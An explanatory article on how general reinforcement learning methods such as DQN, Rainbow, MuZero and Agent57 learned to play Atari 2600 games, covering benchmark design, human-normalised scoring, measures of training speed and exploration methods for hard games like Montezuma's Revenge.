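# How quickly general learning methods could master classic arcade games

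## What does it mean for a system to master an arcade game quickly?

The Atari 2600 is a home video game console released in 1977. Since 2013, AI researchers have used its games to test general learning methods, which start with no knowledge of a game and improve by playing it. Forecasters also use the games to predict when AI will reach particular milestones, because game scores can be used to check the predictions. Deciding whether a milestone has been reached requires specifying which games count and whose score is the standard. The speed of progress toward a milestone can be measured in years of research, hours of play, running time or computation, and these measures can give different answers.

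### The console and the software

The console is very limited by modern standards, with a 1.19 MHz processor and 128 bytes of working memory. A typical cartridge holds 2 to 4 kilobytes. Each screen image, or frame, is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and the console draws 60 frames a second. A joystick with a single button allows 18 actions. Developers made more than 500 games for the machine.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) turned this library into a test for learning programs. The software it introduced, known as ALE, runs the games on an ordinary computer through Stella, an open-source emulator. ALE sends the program a frame, receives a joystick action, reads the score and reports when the game is over. The points gained from one frame to the next are the program's reward. This makes every game a reinforcement learning problem, in which the program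 learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, earning points for each brick and losing a life for each missed ball. A person starts the game already knowing how balls bounce, as Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) point out in *From Pixels to Actions*, but a learning program has only the pixels, the available actions and the score. At first it moves the paddle at random, and occasionally the paddle hits the ball, a brick breaks and the score goes up. Over many such accidents, the program gets better at estimating which movements lead to points in which situations, even when the points arrive much later. The system that Kumaran, Hassabis and their colleagues at DeepMind built eventually learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall, so that the ball slipped through and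 knocked out bricks from behind.

Bellemare and colleagues proposed competence across the whole range of Atari games as a stepping stone towards general AI. They believed this competence was "attainable in a short time-frame", which was already a forecast, though without a date.

### How researchers chose the 57 games

Researchers who choose their own test problems can easily choose ones that favor their method, so Bellemare and colleagues picked their test games at random. They started from the 381 Atari 2600 games that Wikipedia listed in July 2012 and kept the 123 that had their own Wikipedia page and a single-player mode, ran in the ALE, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. They drew 50 of these as a test set and set aside five more games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) for adjusting their methods beforehand, for a total of 55.

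Later researchers made the standard set of 57 from those 55 by dropping four of the randomly drawn games (Carnival, Elevator Action, Journey Escape and Pooyan) and adding six others (Defender, Phoenix, Pitfall!, Solaris, Surround and Yars' Revenge). So 46 of the 57 come from the random draw, five from the tuning set and six from later choices. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, traces 55 of the 57 to the original list when the correct number is 51, but her argument still holds. If most of the games are a random sample, a method that plays them all well can probably play other Atari 2600 games well too. However, the sample leans towards games famous enough to have a Wikipedia page. It has also stayed the same for over a decade, and Grace acknowledges that methods may have grown to fit these games, though she thinks a large effect is unlikely.

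### Scoring against a human tester

Raw scores are hard to interpret because 400 points is excellent in Breakout and poor in many other games, so researchers usually compare a system's score in each game with a person's. In an early comparison, Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never played an Atari game, averaging five attempts at each of a few games. The best of their simple learning methods outscored the beginner in all five games for which they print a comparison in the body of their article, including Asterix (987 against 620) and Zaxxon (3,365 against 820). They warned that the beginner's scores were not accurate human-level benchmarks, and human scores do vary widely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives a human reference score of 7,536 for Asterix, under somewhat different rules of play.

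The standard that lasted is a human baseline DeepMind published in 2015. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, compared a system named the deep Q-network, or DQN, with a professional games tester on 49 games. The tester practiced each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The human baseline is the average score from those episodes. The tester used the same emulator as DQN, at the normal 60 frames a second, with the sound off and no pausing, saving or reloading. Critics have since questioned how good the tester was.

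Mnih and colleagues put random play at 0% and the tester at 100%:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The random player picked a new action ten times a second, since that is about as fast as a person can press the fire button. With the 2015 scores, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploration in which points are very rare, come out like this:

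| Game | Random | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 399.5 / 30.1 = 1,327% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0 / 4,367 = 0% |

The same system scored thirteen times the human mark in one game and no points in the other. Mnih and colleagues counted 75% or more of the human mark as broadly human-level, and DQN reached that level in 29 of the 49 games. Much of the later work uses a threshold of 100%.

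The percentages also magnify small differences when the human and random scores are close together. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, random play loses by 18.6 points on average and the tester lost by 15.5. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021), which reimplemented DQN to run faster, lists the original at −18.1, or 16%, and its own version at −15.6, or 97%, a difference of only 2.5 points. Percentages can also fall below zero, as when DQN scored −350% in the same game under another set of starting rules.

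Starting rules matter in easier cases too. According to *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), DQN scores 43% on the maze game Alien when each attempt opens with a short, random period of inactivity, but 7% when it opens from a point partway through a human's game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), by Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, found that evaluation methods had come to differ so widely that scores from different papers were not always comparable.

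To rank methods, researchers want one number for the whole set of games, and it matters a lot whether they use the mean or the median. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists DQN's normalised scores game by game. Over the 22 games alphabetically from Alien to Freeway, they range from 1.4% in Asteroids to 1,651% in Atlantis. DQN is below the human baseline in 12 of these games and its median score is 83%, but its mean is 321%, which suggests a player far beyond any human. Without Atlantis and Breakout, the mean drops to 204%, while the median drops only to 80%.

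For this reason, the median over the 57 games has become the most common summary, as Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2023) note in *Atari-5*. But a method could score zero in 28 games and still have a very high median, so a median above 100% is a much weaker achievement than beating the human baseline in every game. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, adds that researchers can raise the median by adjusting their settings for the games whose scores lie near the middle. He recommends publishing both figures.

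### Four meanings of "quickly"

Most forecasts are about calendar time, the number of years before anyone has a method that can do the task. This depends on funding and interest as much as on difficulty, so the survey question that Grace discusses was about when a task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

Hours of play measure how much experience a method needs once it exists. A method that needs little play to reach a given score has high sample efficiency. This is the fairest comparison with people, who get the hang of Breakout within minutes, and it is the measure on which the early systems did worst. Researchers usually count play in frames, and at 60 frames a second the conversion is simple:

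| Amount of play | Frames | Agent decisions, one every four frames | Time at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full test episode | 18,000 | 4,500 | 5 minutes |
| A short practice session | 72,000 | 18,000 | 20 minutes |
| Atari 100k | 400,000 | 100,000 | about 1.9 hours |
| A long practice limit | 21.6 million | 5.4 million | 100 hours |
| DQN's training on each game | 200 million | 50 million | 38.6 days |

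The Atari 100k test allows a method 100,000 decisions per game, usually on 26 games. That is close to the two hours of practice that DeepMind gave its human tester. Forecasters have used limits of 20 minutes and 100 hours in their questions.

Frame counts for the same amount of play can differ by a factor of four. Most agents choose an action only on every fourth frame and repeat it in between, and some authors count only the frames on which the agent acts. Mnih and colleagues write that DQN trained for 50 million frames, or around 38 days of play. Fifty million console frames would last less than ten days, so each frame in their count must stand for four, for a total of 200 million. Aitchison and colleagues write that training frames grew more than a thousandfold from DQN to Agent57, a 2020 DeepMind system. Fan gives Agent57 100 billion frames, nearly 53 years of play, which is 500 times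 DQN's 200 million. The larger figure probably comes from treating DQN's 50 million as console frames.

Wall-clock time is the real time that passes while the system trains. It can be far shorter than the same amount of play would take at normal speed. In 2013 the ALE could already emulate up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed, and at that rate 200 million frames take a little over nine hours to emulate. Aitchison and colleagues note that training the agent takes much more computation than running the game. But a laboratory with enough machines can run many copies of the game at once and pool the data, fitting years of play into days.

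The fourth measure, computation, is the total amount of processing across all machines, so running copies in parallel does not reduce it. A method can use more computation to reduce the amount of play it needs, for instance by going over the same recorded experience many times.

Bellemare and colleagues ran an experiment in which the measures give different results. Alongside their learning programs, they tested a planning program that did not learn. Before each move, it used the emulator to try out possible continuations, then restored the game and made the move that looked best. In Asterix it scored 290,700, against 987 for the best learning program. It needed no training, so it was instantaneous when measured by hours of practice. But it took about 15 seconds to choose each move, and a move lasted a twelfth of a second, so a five-minute game could take 15 hours. It also relied on saving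 and restoring the game, which the human tester was not allowed to do. In such cases, Fan counts the frames a system uses for planning along with those it uses for training, and by that count the program used an enormous amount of play.

### What "general" requires

A programmer who knows Breakout can write a few lines of code that keep the paddle under the ball. The Atari tests are interesting because they rule this out, requiring one method to play every game with the same settings and no game-specific knowledge from its designers.

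DQN came close to this. Mnih and colleagues used the same learning procedure, network architecture and numerical settings for all 49 games. They list the prior knowledge that remained: the input consists of images, and the program is given the game's score, the number of actions available (but not what they do) and the number of lives left. But they trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so the network that had learned Breakout was no use for Pong. In this literature, "general" usually describes the method, and rarely a single trained player that can move from one game to the next.

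Game knowledge can still enter through a method's settings. Bellemare and colleagues wanted researchers to adjust their methods on the five tuning games and then test them on the rest, ideally only once. One of their own methods, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the tuning games but badly on the others, so results on tuning games may not carry over to unseen ones. DeepMind chose DQN's settings by an informal search on five games, including Breakout, so DQN's 1,327% on Breakout is not a result on an unseen game. Game knowledge can also enter through the controls. The ALE can supply the smallest set of actions that a given game needs, which spares the agent from finding out that most of the 18 do nothing useful. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) counts this shorter list as game-specific knowledge and uses all 18 actions, but observes that most research with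 comparable rules still uses the shorter list. Grace calls the phrase "no game-specific knowledge" somewhat ambiguous, and a strict reader could fail systems that most researchers would pass.

### How to score a forecast

A forecasting question therefore has to specify the games, the score, the amount of play and the deadline in advance. The question's resolution is the decision about whether the event happened under those terms. The forecast can then be graded.

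The usual grade for forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a system will beat the human baseline at Breakout by a certain date, and a 70% chance that it will do so at Montezuma's Revenge. The first happens and the second does not. The squared gaps are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so the Brier score is their mean, 0.25. A perfect score is 0, and someone who knows nothing about the games can get 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. If the second forecast had been 40%, its squared gap would have been 0.16 and the Brier score 0.085.

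## How can one learning method play dozens of different games?

Before 2013, a general program could play Atari games by learning from features that people had designed or by planning with the emulator, and Bellemare and colleagues tested both methods. One learning program removed the background from the screen, divided the rest into a grid of 16 by 14 tiles and noted which of 128 colors appeared in each tile, for a total of 28,672 yes-or-no facts. It learned a weight for each fact and added up the weights to estimate how good an action was. Linear learners of this kind did better than simple strategies, such as repeating one action forever, in 40 of the 55 games. Two search programs that planned with the emulator together beat the learners and the simple strategies in 49 games. In four of the other six games (Freeway, Private Eye, Montezuma's Revenge and Venture), points are rare and lie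 too far ahead for a short search to find.

DQN learns its own features from the screen. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented the first version and tested it on seven games. The 2015 version, which DeepMind compared with its human tester on 49 games, works in nearly the same way. Researchers had reason to doubt that a neural network could learn like this. TD-Gammon had used one to reach a superhuman level at backgammon two decades earlier, but similar attempts at chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Theorists had also shown that a network's estimates could diverge under this kind of training, so most researchers had kept to linear methods, which had better guarantees of convergence.

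### From the screen to an action

DQN converts each screen to grayscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels. A single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so the program stacks the last four images and feeds them into the network. The first layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge or a ball, wherever it appears. Later layers combine these responses, and the last layer gives one number for each available action. The filters start out random and change during training, so the same initial network can learn to detect bricks in one game and submarines in another.

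Each output number is an action value, written Q(s, a). It estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and then plays as well as it can. Later rewards count for less. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) lists DQN's discount factor as 0.99, so a reward loses 1% of its value for each decision before it arrives. At 15 decisions a second, a point seven seconds away is worth about 0.35 now, and a point a minute away is worth almost nothing.

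The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value. Otherwise it picks one at random, because an action with a low estimate may be better than it looks, and the agent can only find out by trying it. The 2013 version started with entirely random play and reduced the share of random actions to 10% over the first million frames.

Games score points on very different scales, which is a problem for any method that must use the same settings for all of them. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, while Chopper Command allows up to 999,900, as Fan points out. During training, DQN counts every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. This lets one learning rate work for all the games, but the agent can't tell a large reward from a small one. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues made one exception to their uniform settings. Their agent normally acted on every fourth frame, but the lasers in Space Invaders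 blink at a rate that made them invisible on those frames, so the agent acted on every third frame in that game.

### The Q-learning update

At first the action values are meaningless, and the program has no list of correct ones to learn from. Q-learning, which dates from 1989, gets around this by checking each estimate against a slightly later one. After an action, the agent has received a reward r and sees a new situation s′. The reward plus the discounted value of the best action in s′ should be a somewhat better estimate of Q(s, a) than the old one, because part of it has now actually happened. The update moves the old value part of the way towards this target:

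target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (target − old Q(s, a))

Here γ is the discount factor, the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets the step size.

Suppose the agent is playing Breakout and moves the paddle left, an action with a current value of 0.50. The ball breaks a brick, which gives a reward of 1. In the new situation, the values are 0.80 for moving left, 1.20 for staying still and 0.90 for moving right. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.20 = 2.188, which is 1.688 above the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the original move becomes 0.50 + 0.1 × 1.688 = 0.669.

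This change then affects the value of the previous move. Say that move had a value of 0.40, earned no points, and led to a situation where going left is the best option. Its target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.669 = 0.662, so its value rises to 0.426. Over many games, credit for the brick spreads back to the paddle stroke that sent the ball up and the movements that put the paddle in the right place.

A table with an entry for every possible screen would be impossibly large, so DQN instead adjusts the weights of its network to shrink the squared gap between target and estimate (1.688² = 2.85 in the example). It uses a much smaller learning rate of 0.00025. Because all screens share the same weights, an update for one screen also changes the values for similar screens, which lets the agent handle situations it has never seen.

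### Replay and the target network

Sharing weights also makes learning unstable. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and the agent's current behavior determines which frames it receives next. If moving left has the highest estimated value, most of the new data will come from the left side of the screen, and training on that data alone can trap the network in a poor strategy or make its value estimates diverge.

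DQN deals with this through experience replay. It stores its last million transitions, or about 18.5 hours of play at normal speed. Each transition consists of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. After every four decisions, DQN trains on a random batch of 32 transitions, which mixes old and new experience from many different games. It uses each transition about eight times on average, so it also learns more from the same amount of play. When DeepMind's researchers switched replay off, performance deteriorated severely, according to Kumaran and Hassabis.

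The targets cause trouble too, because they come from the network that is being trained. An update that raises the value of one screen tends to raise the values of the screens that follow it, which raises the next targets too. The 2015 version therefore computes its targets with a target network, a copy of the main network that stays fixed until the program replaces it with a newer copy. In the Breakout example, the values 0.80, 1.20 and 0.90 would come from the target network.

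### What DQN could and could not play

The 2013 results show how uneven the method was. The last column applies the human-normalised formula to the scores that Mnih and colleagues published.

| Game | Random | Best earlier learner | DQN | Human | DQN, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
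| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat the earlier linear learners in all seven games and the human player in three. Mnih and colleagues described its Beam Rider result as close to human performance, though at 53% of human level it would have missed the 75% mark they adopted two years later. They attributed the weak results in Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders to the need for a strategy that works over long time scales. In Space Invaders, an older evolutionary program with a hand-built object detector scored 1,720 in its best game, against 1,075 in DQN's best.

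With a larger network, the 2015 version beat earlier learning methods in 43 of 49 games. It still failed in games where points are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must take a long series of correct actions before it earns any points, and occasional random moves almost never produce the whole series. If no reward ever arrives, every target consists only of the network's own arbitrary values, so the updates carry no information about which actions earn points.

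Researchers soon questioned how much of the success was due to deep learning. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) identified assumptions built into the structure of DQN's network and turned them into simple features for a linear learner, which achieved scores competitive with DQN's. A good part of DQN's advantage may therefore have come from sensible assumptions about game screens that people could have supplied by hand. But nobody had done so until they had DQN to copy, and the methods that later scored much higher all kept a deep network.

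### Repairs to DQN

Over the next few years, researchers looked for faults in DQN and fixed them one at a time. The table gives median scores over the 57 games. Hessel and colleagues compiled the figures up to Rainbow, all from games that begin with a random period of inactivity. The Ape-X score is for the system in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018), and the MuZero score comes from *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021).

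| Method | Year | What it added | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | | 79% |
| Double DQN | 2015 | less overestimation | 117% |
| Prioritized replay, with Double DQN | 2015 | more practice on surprising transitions | 140% |
| Dueling network, with Double DQN | 2015 | separate values for situations and actions | 151% |
| C51 | 2017 | a distribution of possible rewards | 164% |
| Rainbow | 2017 | a combination of six improvements | 223% |
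| Ape-X | 2018 | many copies of the game at once | 434% |
| MuZero | 2019 | planning in a learned model | 731% |

All of these except Ape-X used 200 million frames per game. Ape-X used about 23 billion, so its lead over Rainbow comes partly from training on more frames.

Double DQN corrects an upward bias in the Q-learning target. When several actions are equally good but their estimates contain random errors, taking the maximum selects the action with the highest error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* gives a simple case where the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The highest of m estimates is then too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.6 for four actions and 0.89 for the full eighteen. A uniform overestimate would not change which actions the agent chooses, but in practice the errors vary between situations, and each update passes them on to the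 estimates for earlier situations. In six test games, DQN's estimates ended up consistently higher than the rewards its play earned. In the two games with the most extreme overestimates, its scores fell as the overestimation began.

The remedy needs almost nothing extra, because DQN already has two networks. The main network chooses the best next action, and the target network supplies that action's value. In the Breakout example, suppose the main network gives 0.70 for left, 0.80 for staying still and 1.00 for right. It chooses right, which has a value of 0.90 in the target network, so the target becomes 1 + 0.99 × 0.90 = 1.891 instead of 2.188. Some bias remains, because the target network is an older copy of the main one and tends to have the same errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* trains two sets of action values instead, which reduces overestimation further and beats Double DQN in 47 of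 the 57 games.

Prioritized replay changes which memories the agent trains on. DQN picks them at random, although most contain little that is new. Prioritized replay makes a memory more likely to be picked if the gap between target and estimate was large the last time the agent trained on it. The broken brick in the example, with a gap of 1.688, would be picked more often than a moment when the ball crosses an empty screen as predicted.

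A dueling network splits the action value into the value of the situation and the advantage of each action over the average action:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A(s, a′) over all actions

If a situation's value V(s) is 2.0 and the advantages are 0.3 for left, 0 for staying still and −0.3 for right, the action values are 2.3, 2.0 and 1.7. When the agent learns that the situation is better than it estimated, it can raise V(s), which corrects all three action values at once, including those of the actions it didn't try.

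C51, the system in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), learns the probability of different totals of future reward. Suppose a risky move brings 4 points half the time and nothing otherwise. DQN would learn the average, 2, which never occurs. C51 assigns probabilities to 51 totals spaced evenly from −10 to 10, so it would learn to put half the probability on 0 and half on 4. It still chooses the action with the best average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent book on the field, explains that the benefit comes from the training, because a whole distribution gives the network more to learn from than a single number. After 50 million frames, C51 had already outscored fully trained DQN in 45 of the 57 games.

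Small differences between these medians mean little. C51's developers reported 178%, but Hessel and colleagues got 164% when they ran it themselves. That gap is about as large as the one between C51 and the dueling network. The ranking also depends on how attempts start. When they start from points in human games, prioritized replay moves from last of the three to first, with 128% against 125% for C51 and 117% for the dueling network.

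### Rainbow and the parts that mattered

Since these repairs address different faults, Hessel and colleagues combined them in one agent, Rainbow, with the same settings for all 57 games. Besides the four improvements above, Rainbow has multi-step learning and noisy layers. Multi-step learning adds up the actual rewards from the next three decisions before using an estimate for the rest, so a reward affects the estimates for earlier decisions sooner. Noisy layers add random noise to the network instead of having the agent occasionally act at random. The network can learn to reduce the noise's effect sooner in some situations than in others, and where it does, the agent experiments less.

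Rainbow matched DQN's final median score after 7 million of its 200 million frames and passed the best of the other methods within 44 million. Its own final median was 223%, or 153% when attempts started from points in human play. DQN still scored higher in two games.

To find out which parts were responsible, Hessel and colleagues trained six more agents, each with one part removed. The median dropped sharply without prioritized replay or without multi-step learning, and the full agent did better than either of these reduced versions in 53 of the 57 games. Distributional learning was the next most important part. Removing it made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames, but after that the reduced agent fell behind, mainly in games where scores were near or above the human baseline. Noisy layers raised the median and helped a lot in several games, though they slightly lowered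 the score in others. Removing the dueling structure or double Q-learning hardly changed the median, although in each case scores rose in some games and fell in others.

The last result seems odd because double Q-learning on its own had raised DQN from 79% to 117%. Hessel and colleagues suspect that another part of Rainbow was already preventing the overestimation that double Q-learning corrects. Rainbow's distribution stops at 10, and the actual totals were often higher, so the agent underestimated its rewards even without double Q-learning. This kind of ablation measures what a part contributes when the other five are present, so a part can look useless if another has the same effect. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021), as summarized in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, revisited Rainbow and argued that the parts can also interact differently on smaller benchmarks.

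### Parallel play, memory and planning

Rainbow ran on a single graphics processor. Ape-X keeps much of its learning method but divides the work among many machines. Many actors each play their own copy of the game, using a recent copy of the network. They calculate an initial priority for every transition and send the transitions and priorities to a shared memory. One learner draws the most useful transitions from that memory, updates the network and periodically sends the new weights back to the actors. Prioritized replay suits this arrangement because the actors produce far more experience than the learner can process.

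DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X choose their actions from the last four images, which cover about a quarter of a second, so anything that left the screen earlier has no influence on the next move. R2D2, which Kapturowski and colleagues described in September 2018, added a memory to the distributed design and scored well above Ape-X. The memory is an LSTM, a network layer that carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and learns what to keep and what to drop. The LSTM in SEED, a later agent, has 512 units, according to *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, which compares SEED's design with those of DQN and Ape-X.

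MuZero, the system in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), brought back the search that had done so well before 2013, but it searches with a model learned from experience instead of the emulator. The model turns the screen into a hidden state, a set of numbers that doesn't have to resemble the screen, so it never has to predict pixels that don't affect the outcome. From a hidden state and a possible action, the model predicts the next hidden state and the reward. It also predicts which actions are promising from there and how much reward they will bring in the long run. MuZero follows many imagined sequences of actions, concentrates on the better ones and then makes a real move. The same method played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. DQN's relatives had been weak at these games because the games demand precise calculation many moves ahead.

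The scores in the table are now out of date. Ape-X doubled Rainbow's median score within half a year, and R2D2 passed Ape-X six months later. MuZero scored 731% with limited play, and its developers also trained it on 20 billion frames per game. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first system to exceed the human baseline in all 57 games, helped by a controller that adjusts how much the agent explores. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes a few Atari games as having been difficult to play well, including the ones DQN had played badly.

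Fan found, however, that MuZero had a higher mean and median than Agent57, because Agent57's advantage lay in the few hardest games, which affect the median very little. When he replaced the human tester's scores with human world records, GDI-H3, a 2021 method he helped develop, had a mean of 154%, compared with 126% for Agent57. MuZero's median was much higher than GDI-H3's against the tester's scores, but lower against the records.

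## Why did a few games resist for years longer?

By 2019, long training runs had pushed median scores to around twenty times the human mark. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, list a median of 1,936% for R2D2 and 2,382% for MuZero. But R2D2 was still below the human baseline in five of the 57 games and MuZero in six, including these four:

| Game | Random | Human | R2D2 | MuZero |
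|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 2,667 | 0 |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 0 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 11,248 | 57 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −17,798 | −29,968 |

The human scores come from a different set than those in DeepMind's 2015 article, which lists a human score of 4,367 for Montezuma's Revenge. In Skiing, both systems did worse than random play.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020), an announcement on DeepMind's website, sorts the four games into two pairs. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, rewards are so rare that an agent must explore a great deal to find any. In Solaris and Skiing, rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them.

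Skiing is the clearest case of a late reward. The player races downhill through a series of gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. The score arrives only at the end of the run, so even a gate missed near the top isn't penalized until then. Discounting makes this worse. With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, a reward one minute away, or 900 decisions, keeps about 0.01% of its value. With a factor of 0.997 it keeps 7%, and with 0.9999 it keeps 91%. But a factor that high makes learning very unstable in many other games, so researchers couldn't just raise it for all 57.

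The division into pairs is not entirely clean. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) groups Solaris with Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall as hard-exploration games with sparse rewards, but lists Skiing among the games that are easy to explore.

### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge, which was later the subject of forecasting questions, has three levels of 24 rooms each, arranged in a pyramid and full of traps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps needed to earn the first points: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump to a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a golden key. The player then has to go back and use the key on one of two doors.

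Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, treat the route to the key as five stages whose probabilities multiply. If random play had a one in ten chance of completing each stage, it would reach the key once in 100,000 attempts, and a sixth stage would make that once in a million. They write that uniformly random actions in the real game earn a reward about once in half a million steps, which is about nine hours of play if each step is one agent decision.

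DQN can learn little from such rare successes. At that rate, its memory of the last million transitions would contain only about two with a reward, and it would train on each about eight times before discarding it. Until it learns from these rewards, it mostly follows arbitrary estimates, so it may find the key even less often than a random player would.

Pitfall has an added difficulty because random play loses points. R2D2 and MuZero both scored exactly 0, which suggests that they learned to avoid the penalties but never found a treasure.

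### Counting what is new

One remedy is to give the agent a second reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. If it has seen the top of the first ladder a thousand times and the bottom only twice, it should earn a reward for going down, even though the game awards no points for it. If there were few situations, a program could count its visits to each and reduce the reward as the count rises. But an Atari screen rarely repeats exactly, so nearly every count would be zero.

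In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate, called a pseudo-count. A statistical model of the screens assigns each new screen a probability, ρ, and then a higher probability, ρ′, after learning from that screen. A large rise means that the screen was unfamiliar:

pseudo-count = ρ × (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

bonus = 0.05 / √(pseudo-count + 0.01)

If the probability rises from 0.0100 to 0.0198, the pseudo-count is 1, as if the agent had seen the screen once before, and a rise from 0.1000 to 0.1089 gives a pseudo-count of 10. The agent receives a bonus of 0.5 for a completely new screen, half of what DQN would record for any gain in points, and 0.005 for a screen with a pseudo-count of 100. Because the model treats similar screens as partly familiar, a moving enemy does not make an old room look entirely new.

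After 50 million frames, an agent with this bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, compared with two for the same agent without it. Its average score at 100 million frames was 3,439, still below the human baseline, though one run consistently reached 6,600. The result also depended on details of the training. When Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus to A3C, a method that learns from several games in parallel, the average after 200 million frames was 1,127. It fell to 143 when they treated each lost life as the end of an attempt. In Pitfall, the bonus lowered A3C's score from −9 to −156.

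*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) continued this approach, using a neural network to model the screens. Salimans and Chen list the method's score in Montezuma's Revenge as 3,706, so a better model of the screens did not close the gap by itself.

### Learning from a person's game

In 2018, several groups avoided most of the exploration by using recordings of people who had already found the rewards. Ape-X DQfD, which used a version of Q-learning and also learned to imitate a demonstrator's actions, scored 29,384 in Montezuma's Revenge. Another system, which learned to reach the same situations as a player in a YouTube video, scored 41,098.

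Salimans and Chen needed only one demonstration and did not train their agent to imitate it. They recorded about 15 minutes of play worth 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. The agent first trained from a point just before the end of the recording, where it had to match the score the demonstration earned from there on. Once at least 20% of its attempts succeeded, they moved the starting point a little earlier. In the first room, for example, the agent would start right in front of the key, then halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the enemy, until it could play from the start of the game.

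Suppose a task needs 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, and any mistake sends the agent back to the beginning. Random play needs on the order of 2²⁰, or about a million, steps to succeed once. If the agent works backwards from the end, it learns one choice at a time, and the total number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of choices, which is 400 here.

The finished agent scored 74,500, more than its teachers. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, a feature Salimans and Chen had not known about. But its average fell to 10,000 when each frame had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action, a test that Machado and colleagues had proposed. The method also worked much less well in Pitfall. Since a single training run took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, Salimans and Chen could not check how consistent their result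 was.

The method also required being able to restart the emulator from any point in the recording. A person at a console can't do this, and neither can an agent that has to start every game from the beginning.

### Random network distillation

Some curiosity methods reward an agent for failing to predict the next screen, on the theory that unfamiliar places are hard to predict. These methods fail when something on the screen is random. An agent in a room with a television showing static could collect rewards forever by watching it, because it can never predict the next image.

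*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gave an agent a prediction problem with a fixed answer. One neural network, whose random weights never change, converts each screen into a list of numbers. A second network trains on the screens the agent encounters to produce the same numbers. The novelty reward is the squared difference between the two lists.

Suppose the fixed network turns a screen into 0.3 and −1.2. If the screen is familiar, the second network might produce 0.3 and −1.1, for a reward of 0.1² = 0.01. If the screen shows a new room, it might produce 0.9 and 0.4, for a reward of 0.6² + 1.6² = 2.92. The numbers have no meaning in the game, and only need to be easy to predict for screens like those the second network has trained on and hard to predict for other screens.

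Burda and colleagues also count novelty rewards earned after the character dies. If death ended all future rewards, a dangerous jump towards an unexplored room would not seem worth the risk. Points still stop counting at death, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

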